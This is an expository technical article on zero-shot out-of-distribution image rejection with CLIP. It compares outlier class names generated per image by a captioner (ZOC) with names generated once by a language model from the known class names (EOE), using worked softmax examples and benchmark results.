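# Generated outlier names for zero-shot image rejection: captioners and language models as sources of unseen classes

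## Background: rejecting images that fit none of the given names

In zero-shot out-of-distribution detection, a user gives a computer vision system only a list of class names. Without training on those particular classes, the system must sort the pictures that belong to them into the right classes and reject the rest. The listed classes are the known classes (in-distribution, or ID, in the literature), and a picture from outside the list is an outlier (out-of-distribution, or OOD). One way to reject outliers is to have an image captioner or a language model generate outlier names, which are names of classes missing from the list. The system compares each picture with both the listed and the generated names. If a generated name matches better than any listed one, the picture is probably an outlier, and the system rejects it.

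Rejection matters when a confident wrong answer does more harm than no answer. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) give two examples in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*: a diagnostic system that classifies an unfamiliar disease as a familiar one, and a self-driving car that should hand control to a human when it cannot classify a scene.

An image is an outlier if it fits none of the names on the user's list, even if it looks ordinary. A sharp, well-lit photograph of a zebra is an outlier if the list is horse, cat and lorry, but it stops being one when somebody adds "zebra". Lu and colleagues distinguish this task from anomaly detection, which concerns perceptual irregularities, and from misclassification detection, which concerns mistakes on images that do belong to the list. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, define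 outliers by the user's list alone, regardless of what the model saw in training. Generated names can help because a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures has very likely seen many zebras and can match one to the word "zebra" if a generated name supplies it.

### How CLIP sorts pictures by name

The model is nearly always CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector (512 numbers in the version that most outlier experiments use). Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Within each batch, training raised the cosine similarity between each image and its own text, and lowered the similarity between that image and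 the other texts. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) Images and texts therefore share a single vector space, where a picture of a horse lies near sentences about horses.

Building a classifier then takes little extra work. For each name on the list, one writes a short sentence, or prompt, by default in the form "A photo of a horse." The text encoder turns each prompt into a vector, and the image encoder does the same for the picture. The classifier chooses the name whose prompt has the highest cosine similarity to the picture. Prompts work better than names alone because captions on the internet are seldom single words; they raised accuracy by 1.3 points on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They also give some context to ambiguous names, though not always enough. For example, "crane" in ImageNet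 can mean a machine or a bird, and "boxer" in a list of pets means a dog. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training pictures. CLIP-B/16, the smaller model behind most of the results below, reaches 67.0%.

To get from similarities to something like a degree of confidence, CLIP uses the softmax, which turns the similarities into shares that add up to one. If sᵢ is the picture's similarity to name i, then

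share of name i = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

where the sum runs over all the names on offer and τ is the temperature. The temperature matters more than it may seem to, because CLIP's similarities occupy a narrow band. According to Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, a picture and a matching text typically score around 0.3, and a picture and an unrelated text around 0.1. Dividing by a small temperature stretches these differences before the exponential acts on them. At a temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.01 in similarity makes a name's weight 2.7 times as large, and a lead of 0.06 makes it about 400 times as large. Radford and colleagues let training find the temperature, starting from 0.07, but capped the stretching at a factor of 100. That cap is where the figure of 0.01 comes from.

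### Why every picture gets a label

If CLIP compares an image of a zebra with the names horse, cat and lorry, the similarities might be 0.26, 0.20 and 0.18. (These numbers, and later ones for the same example, are invented but within CLIP's usual range.) At temperature 0.01, the softmax exponents are 26, 20 and 18. Relative to horse, cat then has a weight of 0.0025 and lorry 0.0003, so horse gets a probability of 1/1.0028, or 0.997.

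A share of 0.997 correctly indicates near-certainty that "horse" fits better than "cat" or "lorry", but not that the animal is a horse. The softmax divides the total among the names present, so only the differences between similarities count. If all three similarities were 0.10 lower, "horse" would still take 0.997, although the picture would now match nothing on the list. Ming and colleagues illustrate the same failure with a tree that CLIP labels a bird.

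The obvious repair is a threshold: accept the picture if its best score is high enough, and otherwise reject it. Ming and colleagues proposed a simple version called maximum concept matching, or MCM, which has become the standard baseline. With K known names,

MCM(x) = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ), with i and j running from 1 to K

and the system accepts picture x if MCM(x) reaches a threshold λ. In words, MCM is the largest softmax share when only known names compete. One might wonder why the softmax is there at all, given what it just did to the zebra. Why not put the threshold on the best raw similarity? The trouble is that on a long list the best raw similarities of known pictures and of outliers overlap heavily. What differs more reliably is how far the best match stands out from the rest, and the softmax measures this. At temperature 1, Ming and colleagues' default, the MCM score is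 very nearly (1/K) × (1 + best similarity − average similarity). Known pictures tend to have one name that stands out, while outliers tend to be about equally similar to everything.

Ming and colleagues also prove that, if outliers do behave this way, then above a certain temperature the softmax accepts no more outliers than the raw similarity does. For a list of 100 ImageNet classes, they estimate that temperature at about 0.65, well below their default. The theorem only compares the two scores and doesn't guarantee how many outliers either one catches, so a zebra image that matches "horse" much better than the other names can still be accepted.

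### Measuring rejection

Papers in this literature often report two metrics, FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class images. Lower is better, and an uninformative score would give 95%. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen known-class image scores higher than a randomly chosen outlier, so 100% is perfect and 50% is no better than guessing.

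The two metrics can give quite different impressions. With ImageNet classes as the list of names and four collections of unrelated pictures as outliers, MCM has an average AUROC of 90.8%, which sounds good, but an average FPR95 of 42.7%, meaning it accepts more than two in five outliers. (Without the softmax, FPR95 is 69.1%.) FPR95 is probably more informative for anyone running such a system, since it describes an actual operating point.

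Choosing a threshold that accepts 95% of images from the known classes requires some of those images, because the class names alone are not enough to set it. The finished detector is therefore less strictly zero-shot than the classifier.

### Far, near and fine-grained outliers

How hard an outlier is to reject depends on how much it resembles the list. Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, credit Winkens and colleagues (2020) with the distinction between easy, far outliers and hard, near ones. Telling photographed house numbers from animals and vehicles is a far problem. Telling one collection of everyday objects from another with similar categories is a near one. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use three grades:

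- Far outliers come from classes distant from the known ones, such as a landscape shown to a classifier of car models.
- Near outliers come from different but similar classes. Their example is a zebra when the list has a horse.
- Fine-grained outliers belong to the same family as the known classes, such as an ovenbird when the list has frigatebirds and other species but no ovenbird. Many papers call this case open-set recognition.

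The grade depends on both the picture and the list of names, so the same zebra is a far outlier for the car classifier. Near outliers are much harder to reject. Cao and colleagues measure an FPR95 of 7.1% for MCM when all 200 species of a bird collection are known and the outliers are plants, scenes and textures. The FPR95 is 83.6%, not far from no rejection at all, when half the species are known and the other half are the outliers.

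Most papers use the same few test sets. For far outliers, they usually take the given names from ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes, and the outlier images from four sets that Huang and Li selected to have no classes in common with it. According to Ming and colleagues, iNaturalist has 110 classes of plants, SUN has 50 categories of mostly natural subjects, Places has 50 categories of indoor, urban and natural scenes, and Textures has images of surfaces and abstract patterns. Smaller lists of birds, cars, foods and pets are also tested against these four sets, but MCM alone already has an average FPR95 below 2% on the cars, foods and pets, so a better method can improve only slightly on those three.

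For near outliers, Ming and colleagues built two small subsets of ImageNet. ImageNet-10 has ten classes, including horse, Siamese cat, garbage truck and container ship. ImageNet-20 has twenty classes, such as zebra, timber wolf, steam locomotive and canoe, that are close to the first ten in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. Each subset serves in turn as the list and as the source of outliers. Two larger sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, supply near outliers for the full thousand-class list. For fine-grained outliers, Cao and colleagues randomly split the classes in each of the bird, car, food and pet collections, using half as the list and half as outliers.

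Small differences on these tests are somewhat suspect, because the reported score for a single method can vary between papers. With ImageNet-20 as the list and ImageNet-10 as the outliers, Ming and colleagues report an FPR95 of 12.9% for MCM, Jiang and colleagues 13.0%, and Cao and colleagues 17.4%, a spread of over four points. The three groups agree to within about a point on ImageNet-1K against the four far sets.

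### From sample outliers to outlier names

The idea of showing a classifier what it should reject is older than CLIP. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained detectors on their normal task and an auxiliary collection of outliers at the same time. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the general objective as the ordinary loss on known examples plus λ times a loss on the outliers (this λ is a weight, unrelated to the threshold above). For a classifier, the outlier loss falls as the softmax is spread more evenly over all the classes. The trained model then gives lower top shares to foreign pictures, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that the effect carries over to kinds of outlier absent from training.

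Outlier exposure requires a collection of outlier images, which somebody has to scrape or curate, and a round of training for every new list of names. CLIP makes both avoidable in principle, because it can represent a class by a word. In 2021 Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan gave CLIP the true names of the outlier classes alongside the known ones, which works if those names are available, but in practice they seldom are. Other methods generate names instead. ZOC, by Esmaeilpour and colleagues, captions each test image and uses words from the caption. EOE, by Cao and colleagues, asks a language model to imagine outlier classes from the known names alone, and the paper's title deliberately refers to outlier exposure.

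Whatever the source of the names, the arithmetic is much the same. Add L generated names to the K known ones, let all of them into the denominator, and keep only the known names on top:

S(x) = Σ known exp(sᵢ/τ) / (Σ known exp(sᵢ/τ) + Σ generated exp(sⱼ/τ))

The score is the known names' share of the total. ZOC computes one minus this share, so a high value suggests that the image fits none of the known names. Ming and colleagues also write out the general form while arguing that the extra names are not worth having.

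Methods differ in how they combine the shares into a score. Jiang and colleagues sum the shares of all the known names because CLIP easily confuses sibling classes. If the list has both husky and Alaskan malamute, a picture of a husky may split its share between them, and the largest single share then falls to about a half even though the picture plainly fits a known name. The split does not affect the sum. In their test on ImageNet-1K, which used dictionary words as the extra names, summing gave a slightly better AUROC than taking the maximum (93.8% against 93.5%) and a slightly worse FPR95 (28.2% against 27.5%), so the choice does not seem to matter much there. EOE takes the largest known share and subtracts a quarter of the largest generated share, as an extra penalty for pictures that fit a generated name.

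### The zebra meets a giraffe

In the zebra example, a language model suggests adding "giraffe" to the list horse, cat, lorry. The photograph's similarity to "giraffe" is 0.27, which is 0.01 higher than its similarity to "horse". At temperature 0.01, this gives "giraffe" 2.72 times the weight of "horse". Adding it raises the total weight from 1.003 to 3.721 and lowers the probability of "horse" from 0.997 to 0.27. "Giraffe" is the wrong name for the animal, but it only has to take probability away from "horse". Experiments with the outliers' true names can show how closely a name must match to do this.

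An added name is useful only if the classifier still accepts real horses. Suppose a photograph of a horse has similarities of 0.29 to horse, 0.20 to cat, 0.18 to lorry and 0.24 to giraffe. Giraffe is 0.05 below horse, which at this temperature reduces its weight to 0.0067 and leaves horse with 0.993. Any threshold between 0.27 and 0.993 now separates the two pictures. Before "giraffe" was added, their scores were 0.997 and 0.9999, and a threshold could separate them only by falling within that gap, which is much smaller than the ordinary variation between photographs.

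Replacing "giraffe" with 500 names unrelated to the picture, each with a similarity of 0.18, also lowers the zebra picture's share for "horse". Each name has a negligible weight of 0.0003, but together they weigh 0.168, which reduces the share to about 0.85. If the horse photograph also has a similarity of 0.18 to each added name, its share for "horse" stays at 0.992, because its similarity to "horse" exceeds 0.18 by a larger margin.

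| Names competing with horse | Temperature | Horse's share, zebra photo | Horse's share, horse photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, lorry | 0.01 | 0.997 | 0.9999 |
| cat, lorry, giraffe | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.993 |
| cat, lorry, 500 weak names | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.992 |
| cat, lorry | 1 | 0.349 | 0.356 |
| cat, lorry, giraffe | 1 | 0.258 | 0.266 |

A larger number of names can make up for lower similarity. L names with the same similarity s weigh exactly as much as a single name with similarity s + τ ln L, where τ is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, 500 names add 0.062, so 500 names at 0.18 are equivalent to one name at 0.242. The result is sensitive to small changes in similarity. If the similarity of the 500 names rises from 0.18 to 0.20 for both pictures, the zebra's horse share drops to 0.45, but the real horse's drops to 0.94, so the added names also begin to lower the correct share for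 pictures that fit a given name.

This makes any experiment with generated names harder to interpret. When a method adds several hundred names and rejection improves, the improvement may come from how apt the names are or simply from how many there are. Distinguishing these explanations requires a comparison with an equal number of arbitrarily chosen names.

The last two rows of the table repeat the giraffe case at temperature 1. Horse's share of the zebra photo falls from 0.35 to 0.26, and its share of the horse photo falls by about the same amount. This temperature stretches the scores so little that every name gets about the same weight, so a fourth name takes roughly a quarter of the total for any picture. The gap in horse's share between the two photos hardly changes, from 0.007 to 0.008, so the drop does little to tell them apart.

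Jiang and colleagues' experiments support this. With 10,000 added words on ImageNet-1K, they found that temperatures around 0.01 worked best, with an FPR95 of 25.4%, compared with 52.9% at temperature 1. Some middle values in their series do not fit a smooth curve, so it is less certain how much worse the higher temperature is than that it is worse. A separate test also supports their results. When they removed the exponential and compared raw sums of similarities, FPR95 was 68.3%, against 28.2% for the otherwise identical score with the exponential.

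Ming and colleagues found that MCM, by contrast, works about equally well at any temperature from 0.5 to 100, since it only measures how far the best known name stands above the average of a fixed list. A score that sums over the known names and must detect one good rival among hundreds of poor ones needs a lower temperature. Cao and colleagues print EOE's formula with no temperature, which amounts to a temperature of 1. At that setting the denominator barely distinguishes good matches from poor ones, and the subtracted penalty has to compensate. In the giraffe example, the penalty widens the gap between horse and zebra by about a quarter.

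## The case for captioning each image

A list of known classes such as horse, cat and lorry leaves out a practically endless number of others, so anyone who chooses outlier names in advance has to guess which will appear. ZOC avoids this guess by taking a separate set of outlier names from each test image. Esmaeilpour and colleagues developed the method in 2021 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2022. They describe it as the first to reject outliers without training images of the known classes or prior knowledge of the outliers.

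### From picture to rival names

CLIP can compare an image with text but cannot write text, so ZOC adds a text decoder, a network that produces a sentence one word at a time. The decoder is a version of BERT-large, a 24-layer language model, and it takes the output of CLIP's image encoder as input. Esmaeilpour and colleagues trained it on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with captions written by people, and kept CLIP frozen. The decoder learned to predict each word of the human caption from the encoder's output and the caption's preceding words. The method is zero-shot in the sense that the same trained decoder works with any list of known names.

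For each test picture, ZOC then works as follows:

1. The decoder writes a caption from CLIP's vector for the picture. At every position ZOC keeps the k most probable words, with k = 35, and not only the one that goes into the caption.
2. The kept words join the known names, each in the prompt "This is a photo of a …".
3. CLIP compares all the names with the picture, and the score S is one minus the known names' total softmax share, so outliers should score high.

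With "giraffe" among the kept words, the zebra photo from the earlier example gets an S of about 0.73.

The value of k came from COCO's validation images, where the meaningful names appeared within the top 35 words, so the tuning used no outlier images. In the released code, *tinyimagenet_eval.py*, the script for one of the paper's tests, stops the decoder after nine words because, according to a comment, the object's name comes early in the caption. Nine positions with 35 words each give at most 315 generated names per picture, and fewer when words repeat. The script uses a temperature of 0.01.

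The script also shows that the decoder's only input from the picture is the same 512-number vector that CLIP later compares with the names (the script repeats the vector once to fill the decoder's 1,024 inputs). A caption therefore can't contain any evidence about the picture that CLIP's vector lacks. The decoder adds a learned association between such vectors and words, which narrows a whole vocabulary to about 300 candidates that suit the picture.

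### Why variety matters more than fluency

The usual ways of generating text, such as beam search, look for the best sentence, but Esmaeilpour and colleagues want a set of words that are both relevant to the picture and diverse. In an invented example, the decoder's best caption for the zebra photo is "a horse standing in a field of grass". This caption supplies "field" and "grass", which may not match the picture very well, and "horse", which is already on the list of known classes, so its one mistake would make the rejection fail. But the runners-up for the second word might include "zebra", "giraffe", "cow" and "animal", and any close match among them can take probability away from "horse".

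Adding many extra words does little harm as long as they are irrelevant to pictures of known classes. In the zebra example, the 500 weak names took less than one percent of the total from the real horse.

That condition is the weak point of the approach. The decoder generates words that suit the picture, for horses as well as zebras. For a photo of a horse it is likely to produce "pony", and if "pony" has a similarity of 0.28, it takes more than a quarter of the total. The decoder can also generate a name that is already on the known list. The paper describes a union of two sets, in which a generated "horse" would merge with the listed one, but the script appends the generated words to the known names. When the decoder produces "horse" for a horse, the picture is compared with the same prompt twice, and the listed copy can get at most half of the total. *ClusterMine* (2025), which mines names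 from text collections instead, mentions this overlap as a drawback of ZOC.

### Do stopwords matter?

Many of the 315 words don't name anything. According to a footnote in the paper, stopwords such as "the" and "of" can stay because they occur in every description and so don't affect AUROC, which depends only on how the images rank.

The argument doesn't hold in general. For a given picture, let A be the total softmax weight of the known names, B that of the meaningful generated words and C that of the stopwords. S ranks pictures by B/A without stopwords and by (B + C)/A with them. Even if C were the same for every picture, C/A would vary because A does.

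A small example shows how stopwords can change the ranking. One picture has a similarity of 0.29 to its best known name and 0.28 to its best generated name. For a second picture, these similarities are 0.24 and 0.225. With only these names, S is 0.27 for the first picture and 0.18 for the second, so the first looks more like an outlier. Adding twenty stopwords, each with a similarity of 0.20 to both pictures, leaves the first picture's score at 0.27 but raises the second's to 0.37, which reverses the order.

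So the stopwords probably act much like the 500 weak names in the zebra example, raising the score of pictures that don't match anything on the list very well. This could easily help with outliers, in which case some of ZOC's success would be due to words unrelated to the picture. The paper has no run without stopwords, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### The original experiment

Esmaeilpour and colleagues tested ZOC on small images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (32 by 32 pixels) and TinyImageNet (64 by 64). Most tests used some of a dataset's classes as the known list and the rest as outliers. Two others, CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, used the four non-animal classes of CIFAR-10 as the known list and 10 or 50 animal classes from CIFAR-100 as outliers. The figures are AUROC in percent, averaged over five splits.

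| Test | Known / outlier classes | CLIP's plain softmax | CLIP+CAC (trained) | ZOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 88.0 | 89.3 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 / 80 | 78.1 | 83.5 | 82.1 |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 / 10 | 94.9 | 96.5 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 / 50 | 95.0 | 95.8 | 97.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 / 180 | 80.4 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Average | | 87.3 | 89.9 | 91.0 |

ZOC beat the plain softmax on every test, by 2.6 to 5 points. CLIP+CAC came closer, with an average only 1.1 points below ZOC's. It starts from CLIP's weights, trains on labelled images of the known classes to form a tight cluster for each class, and rejects images that lie far from all the clusters. It scored higher than ZOC on CIFAR-100 and the same on TinyImageNet. The paper's claim to outperform the baselines "by a large margin" is fair for the older methods without CLIP, the best of which averaged 87.0, but not for CLIP+CAC.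 Still, even a tie would count in ZOC's favour, because unlike CLIP+CAC it doesn't need labelled images for each new list of known classes.

With 20 TinyImageNet classes as the known list, more than 40 pictures of skirts correctly scored between 0.8 and 1. The errors were mostly predictable. Tractors often scored low because CLIP matched them to the known names "school bus" and "go-kart", and some koalas were mistaken for orangutans or German shepherds. Evidently, a similar known name can still take most of the total probability, even with rival names generated for each picture.

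The table doesn't show why ZOC did better. The paper has no ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. The stated reason is that ZOC can't function with any part missing, which rules out removing parts but not replacing them. Giving each picture the words generated for another picture would separate the effect of how well the names fit the picture from the effect of how many there are. Keeping only the single best caption would test the argument about diversity.

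The comparison with the plain softmax is inconclusive because ZOC differs from it in several ways. ZOC adds as many as 315 names, chooses them to suit the image, and sums the probabilities of the known classes instead of taking the largest. The baseline may also be somewhat weak. According to Meyer (2023), in *On the Potential and Limits of Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, it is MCM at a temperature of 0.01, whereas Ming and colleagues later recommended 1.

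### What captioning costs

With the plain softmax, the system encodes each known name once and stores the vectors. ZOC has to run the decoder on every picture and then encode that picture's own set of names. A TinyImageNet split has 10,000 test pictures, each with 20 known names and up to 315 generated ones, so ZOC has to encode up to 3.35 million prompts, compared with 20 for the plain softmax.

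Much of this is avoidable, because one could encode every word in the decoder's fixed vocabulary in advance and look up the vectors. The released script does not do this, and it also re-encodes the 20 known names for each image. Precomputing the vectors would still leave the nine decoding steps. *LLM meets Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot One-Class Classification* (2024) also objects to the extra decoder run for each image.

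The same paper gives some evidence of a second drawback, the narrow vocabulary that comes from training on COCO. In its slightly different task, the user names a single class and the system decides whether each picture belongs to it. ZOC's macro F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, was 94 on the scenes of SUN and 92 on food, but only 55 on the plants and animals of iNaturalist. The paper attributes the low score to words learned from COCO, which do not separate specific concepts such as mugwort and sagebrush. This seems right for plants, although a score of 89 on pet breeds suggests that ZOC can sometimes make fine distinctions.

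Esmaeilpour and colleagues acknowledge the limited vocabulary and say they plan to train on a larger caption collection. Ming and colleagues, who rebuilt the pipeline with a captioner trained on more data, say that a decoder trained on COCO does not scale to ImageNet because COCO lacks many of ImageNet's categories. They say this is why the original tests used only small datasets with common classes.

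### Repeats on other datasets

Meyer's master's thesis at the University of Hamburg is a useful check because Meyer had no rival method to promote at this stage. Meyer retrained the decoder by the original recipe and tested ZOC on twelve collections, including birds, flowers, cars, textures, clothing, traffic signs and handwritten digits. Each collection was split at random ten times, with 40% of the classes forming the list of known classes and the other 60% serving as outliers. Unlike the released script, Meyer's version removed known names from the generated names, but it kept the stopwords.

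ZOC's average AUROC was 72.7%, against 71.7% for MCM. This one-point gain is small compared with the variation between splits, which had a standard deviation of 4.8 points for ZOC and 3.2 for MCM. A simple classifier trained on labelled images reached 81.8%. Across the twelve collections, the two zero-shot methods' scores had a correlation of 0.98. Both methods exceeded 90% on CIFAR-10 but scored 55% or less on digits, house numbers and traffic signs, which CLIP classifies poorly. Whether CLIP recognises the known classes seems to matter far more here than where the rival names come from.

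Meyer found a one-point advantage for ZOC where the original paper reported four or five, and part of the difference may come from the baseline. Changing MCM's temperature and the form of its score moved its average in Meyer's tests by up to three points. Meyer concludes that a well-calibrated MCM works almost as well as ZOC and questions whether the captioner is worth the trouble. ZOC's inference was too slow for the thesis's largest experiment, which used 132 pairings of unrelated collections, so the thesis has no evidence on how well captioning detects far outliers.

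Jiang and colleagues tested that in 2024, with all thousand ImageNet names as the list and the four usual far sets as outliers. To test the idea more fairly, they replaced the COCO decoder with LLaVA, a 2023 multimodal model. They had LLaVA describe each picture, then extracted the things mentioned in the descriptions.

This ran into trouble with the known classes. LLaVA would describe an Alaskan malamute as a dog, and since "dog" is not the listed name, a filter that removes exact repeats leaves it in place as a rival. Jiang and colleagues therefore pooled all the extracted words and had ChatGPT remove those similar to an ImageNet name. The remaining words served as the outlier names. (They do not spell out whether each picture then competed only with its own words or with the whole pool.)

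The result was much worse than that of MCM, which uses no generated names. Average AUROC was 81.8%, against 90.8% for MCM, and FPR95 was 85.2%, against 43.9%. On the Textures set, FPR95 reached 98.9%, worse than the 95% that an uninformative score would give.

Jiang and colleagues offer two reasons. The captioner may not have been trained on the outlier's class, so the names it generates may be inaccurate. For pictures of known classes, the captioner may also produce synonyms or close relatives of the correct name, which makes these pictures look like outliers. The second reason fits the numbers especially well, because FPR95 depends on the 5% of known-class pictures that fit the list worst. If the captioner supplies a strong rival name for more than 5% of known-class pictures, the threshold has to drop until it accepts nearly everything.

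It also explains why the problem would have gone unnoticed in 2021. CIFAR-10's names are everyday words such as "bird", "cat" and "dog". Given a picture of a dog, a captioner will produce "dog", and few other names would fit the picture more closely. ImageNet's names are more specific, so an ordinary description of a picture from a known class contains many words that fit the picture but are not on the list.

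It is less clear how far this counts against the idea in general. Jiang and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, and their version apparently took words from one description per picture, without the 35 alternatives at each position that ZOC relies on for diversity. LLaVA is also an early model of its kind. A stronger one would presumably label the malamute correctly, and a filter could then remove that name, but its description would probably still include the dog, the snow and the sled.

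### Later systems

Some later work still makes the names depend on the image but uses a multimodal model to produce them. *Reflexive Guidance* (2024) has vision-language models generate concepts adapted to each image and use them to guide their own detection of outliers. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticises methods that rely on a language model's knowledge for neglecting the image, a criticism that a defender of ZOC could also make. Its system, MM-OOD, uses a multi-round conversation with a multimodal model to find both near and far outliers. The paper reports significant improvements on collections such as Food-101 and also tests the system on ImageNet-1K. But MM-OOD is a new pipeline with reasoning steps that ZOC lacks, so its gains can't be credited to captions alone. Instead of captioning every image, *ANTS* (2025) works from stored test images that already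 look like outliers.

A modern version of the 2021 comparison would keep the CLIP model and the score fixed and compare names from captions with names from other sources. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) has a similar design. It keeps the scoring rule fixed and compares four sets of outlier names on eight vision-language models: dictionary words, close relatives of the known classes written by a GPT model, the two combined, and the outliers' true names. None of the four sets comes from the test image, so the benchmark does not test captioning.

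## The case for imagining outliers from the class names alone

EOE, which Cao and colleagues presented at ICML 2024, uses a language model to generate outlier names once, from the known class names alone, before any image arrives. It then compares every image with the same list, whereas ZOC generates new names for each image.

MCM may accept an outlier because CLIP can't tell the picture from a known class, or because CLIP could but has only the known names to compare the picture with. Cao and colleagues found that CLIP rejects far more outliers when given their true names, so missing names are at least a large part of the problem. EOE depends on a language model's guesses being good enough to stand in for the true names.

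If the class names alone are enough to generate useful outlier names, the practical advantages are considerable. For ImageNet-1K, EOE adds 500 names to the thousand known ones, and the text encoder processes these 1,500 prompts only once, however many pictures the system then classifies. A person can also read the list and remove bad names before the system goes into use. However, the list is a guess about pictures nobody has seen yet, and the method has no way to correct a wrong guess.

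### Three prompts for three kinds of outlier

Almost every class is missing from the list of known classes, so the language model needs guidance about which ones to name. Cao and colleagues observe in their conference slides that MCM easily separates outliers that look unlike the known classes, and that the pairs it confuses often look alike, such as a husky and a wolf. They therefore ask the language model for classes that resemble the known ones but are not among them.

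The kind of resemblance that is useful depends on the kind of outlier, so there are three prompts. Each gives a worked example about other classes, asks the real question, and ends with the start of an answer and a dash, so that the model continues with a list. The main experiments use GPT-3.5, and the results are averages over three separately generated lists.

For far outliers, the user gives the model all the known class names and asks it to summarise them into broad groups by appearance, so that the prompt can handle a list as long as ImageNet's. The model then lists classes that look like these groups but are not directly related to them. In the worked example, the known classes are husky dog, Garfield cat, churches and truck, and the outlier names are black stone, mountain, ginkgo tree, river and rapeseed. For a collection of 101 dishes, GPT-3.5's answer included orchid, sunflower and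 neon graffiti, but also watermelon, so it did not follow the instruction very strictly.

To get near outliers, the user asks for a few look-alikes of each known class, one class at a time. For "horse", GPT-3.5 returned zebra, giraffe and deer. The prompt asks for categories "from broader and different domains", which doesn't fit zebra well. The mismatch probably helped, because zebra is one of the outlier classes when ImageNet-10 is the known list.

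The prompt for fine-grained outliers doesn't ask for classes that look like the known ones, because classes such as bird species already look somewhat alike. The user names the family, lists the known species and asks for others. When half of the food collection was given as known, the answer included durian, affogato and pizza.

The list that GPT-3.5 wrote for ImageNet-1K is nearly all scenery, such as "waterfall", "aurora borealis", "lush green meadow" and "Milky Way galaxy". It is hard to see these as the look-alikes of dogs, tools and vehicles that the far prompt seems to ask for. They do happen to suit the usual test, in which three of the four far sets show plants, natural scenes and places. The list has little that matches the fourth set, Textures, and EOE's FPR95 on that set was almost the same as MCM's. Some of EOE's success on ImageNet may therefore come from a lucky match between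 what GPT-3.5 writes when the instruction is vague and what the benchmark contains.

Because there are three prompts, the user must also know in advance which kind of outlier to expect. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but consider it minor, since the far prompt alone still beat MCM in most of their near and fine-grained tests. They also acknowledge that the language model has to understand the known classes, which it may not if these are very specialised or entirely new. They suggest asking the model whether it understands the names and using MCM if it answers no, or describing the classes in the prompt. They don't report testing either suggestion.

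### A penalty for looking like a generated class

Once the names exist, EOE compares a picture with all K known and L generated names and computes

S(x) = largest known share − β × largest generated share

where both shares come from a softmax over all K + L names, and β is 0.25 in the main results. A low score means rejection.

Cao and colleagues subtract the second term because a picture that looks like a generated class should score lower. Without that term, the generated names would affect the score only through the denominator, by taking part of the total away from the known names. The researchers say that this doesn't change the distribution of scores much, so the generated names would be partly wasted.

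This may seem surprising after the giraffe example, where one name in the denominator was enough, but that was at a temperature of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, every share is close to 1/(K + L), and a little algebra shows what decides the order of the pictures. Let a be a picture's similarity to its best known name, b its similarity to its best generated name, and m its average similarity to all the names. Then, to a good approximation,

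- without the penalty, pictures rank by a − m
- with the penalty, they rank by a − βb − (1 − β)m

Suppose there are 1,500 names, and no generated name has a similarity above 0.18 to the zebra photo. Replacing one of the names at 0.18 with "giraffe", at 0.27, raises the average m by only 0.00006, so without the penalty the score hardly changes. With β at 0.25, the score falls by about 0.0225, more than 300 times the change in m. At this temperature, a single apt name has a noticeable effect only because of the penalty.

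At a low temperature the penalty would matter much less. If one known and one generated name take nearly all of the total, and the known name's share is p, then the score is p − β(1 − p). This increases with p, so subtracting the penalty never changes the order of two such pictures. It changes the order only when several names have substantial shares. For example, it penalises a picture with one strong rival more than a picture with many weak ones.

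### Which temperature EOE uses

The printed formula has no softmax temperature, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, but the experiments could have used another value. The paper mentions only one temperature, the zero used for sampling from GPT-3.5. Xu and colleagues reuse the score in MM-OOD with the same β and don't give a softmax temperature either.

Two clues in the published results suggest a temperature of 1. The first is a run with β set to zero, where 100 generated names join the thousand ImageNet names. FPR95 on the four far sets was 28.9%, 34.9%, 42.2% and 57.2%, each slightly below MCM's 30.9%, 37.6%, 44.7% and 57.9%. Small differences would be expected at a temperature of 1, because 100 names out of 1,100 can shift the average only a little.

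The second piece of evidence comes from the other end of the range, where β is 1. There the average drops out of the approximation, so pictures should rank by a − b, the difference between the two best similarities. Cao and colleagues tested that difference as a separate score, without softmax, and got nearly the same results. FPR95 on Textures was 75.7% for the difference and 75.0% for EOE with β at 1. On the split food collection, it was 44.9% for the difference and 45.4% for EOE. The evidence is indirect, but a temperature of 0.01 probably wouldn't produce both patterns.

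If the temperature is indeed 1, EOE may not be making the best use of its names, since Jiang and colleagues' score worked far better near 0.01. Running EOE's lists at several temperatures, with and without the penalty, would test this.

### How much the penalty adds

Cao and colleagues compared several scores on three hard pairs: ImageNet-1K against Textures, ImageNet-1K against NINCO, and half of the food collection against the other half. MCM had an average FPR95 of 60.2%. Adding generated names to the denominator lowered it to 58.3%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 56.4%, so the two steps contributed about equally. The plain difference a − b averaged 64.9%, worse than using no generated names, so a reasonable list can evidently do harm if the score is badly chosen.

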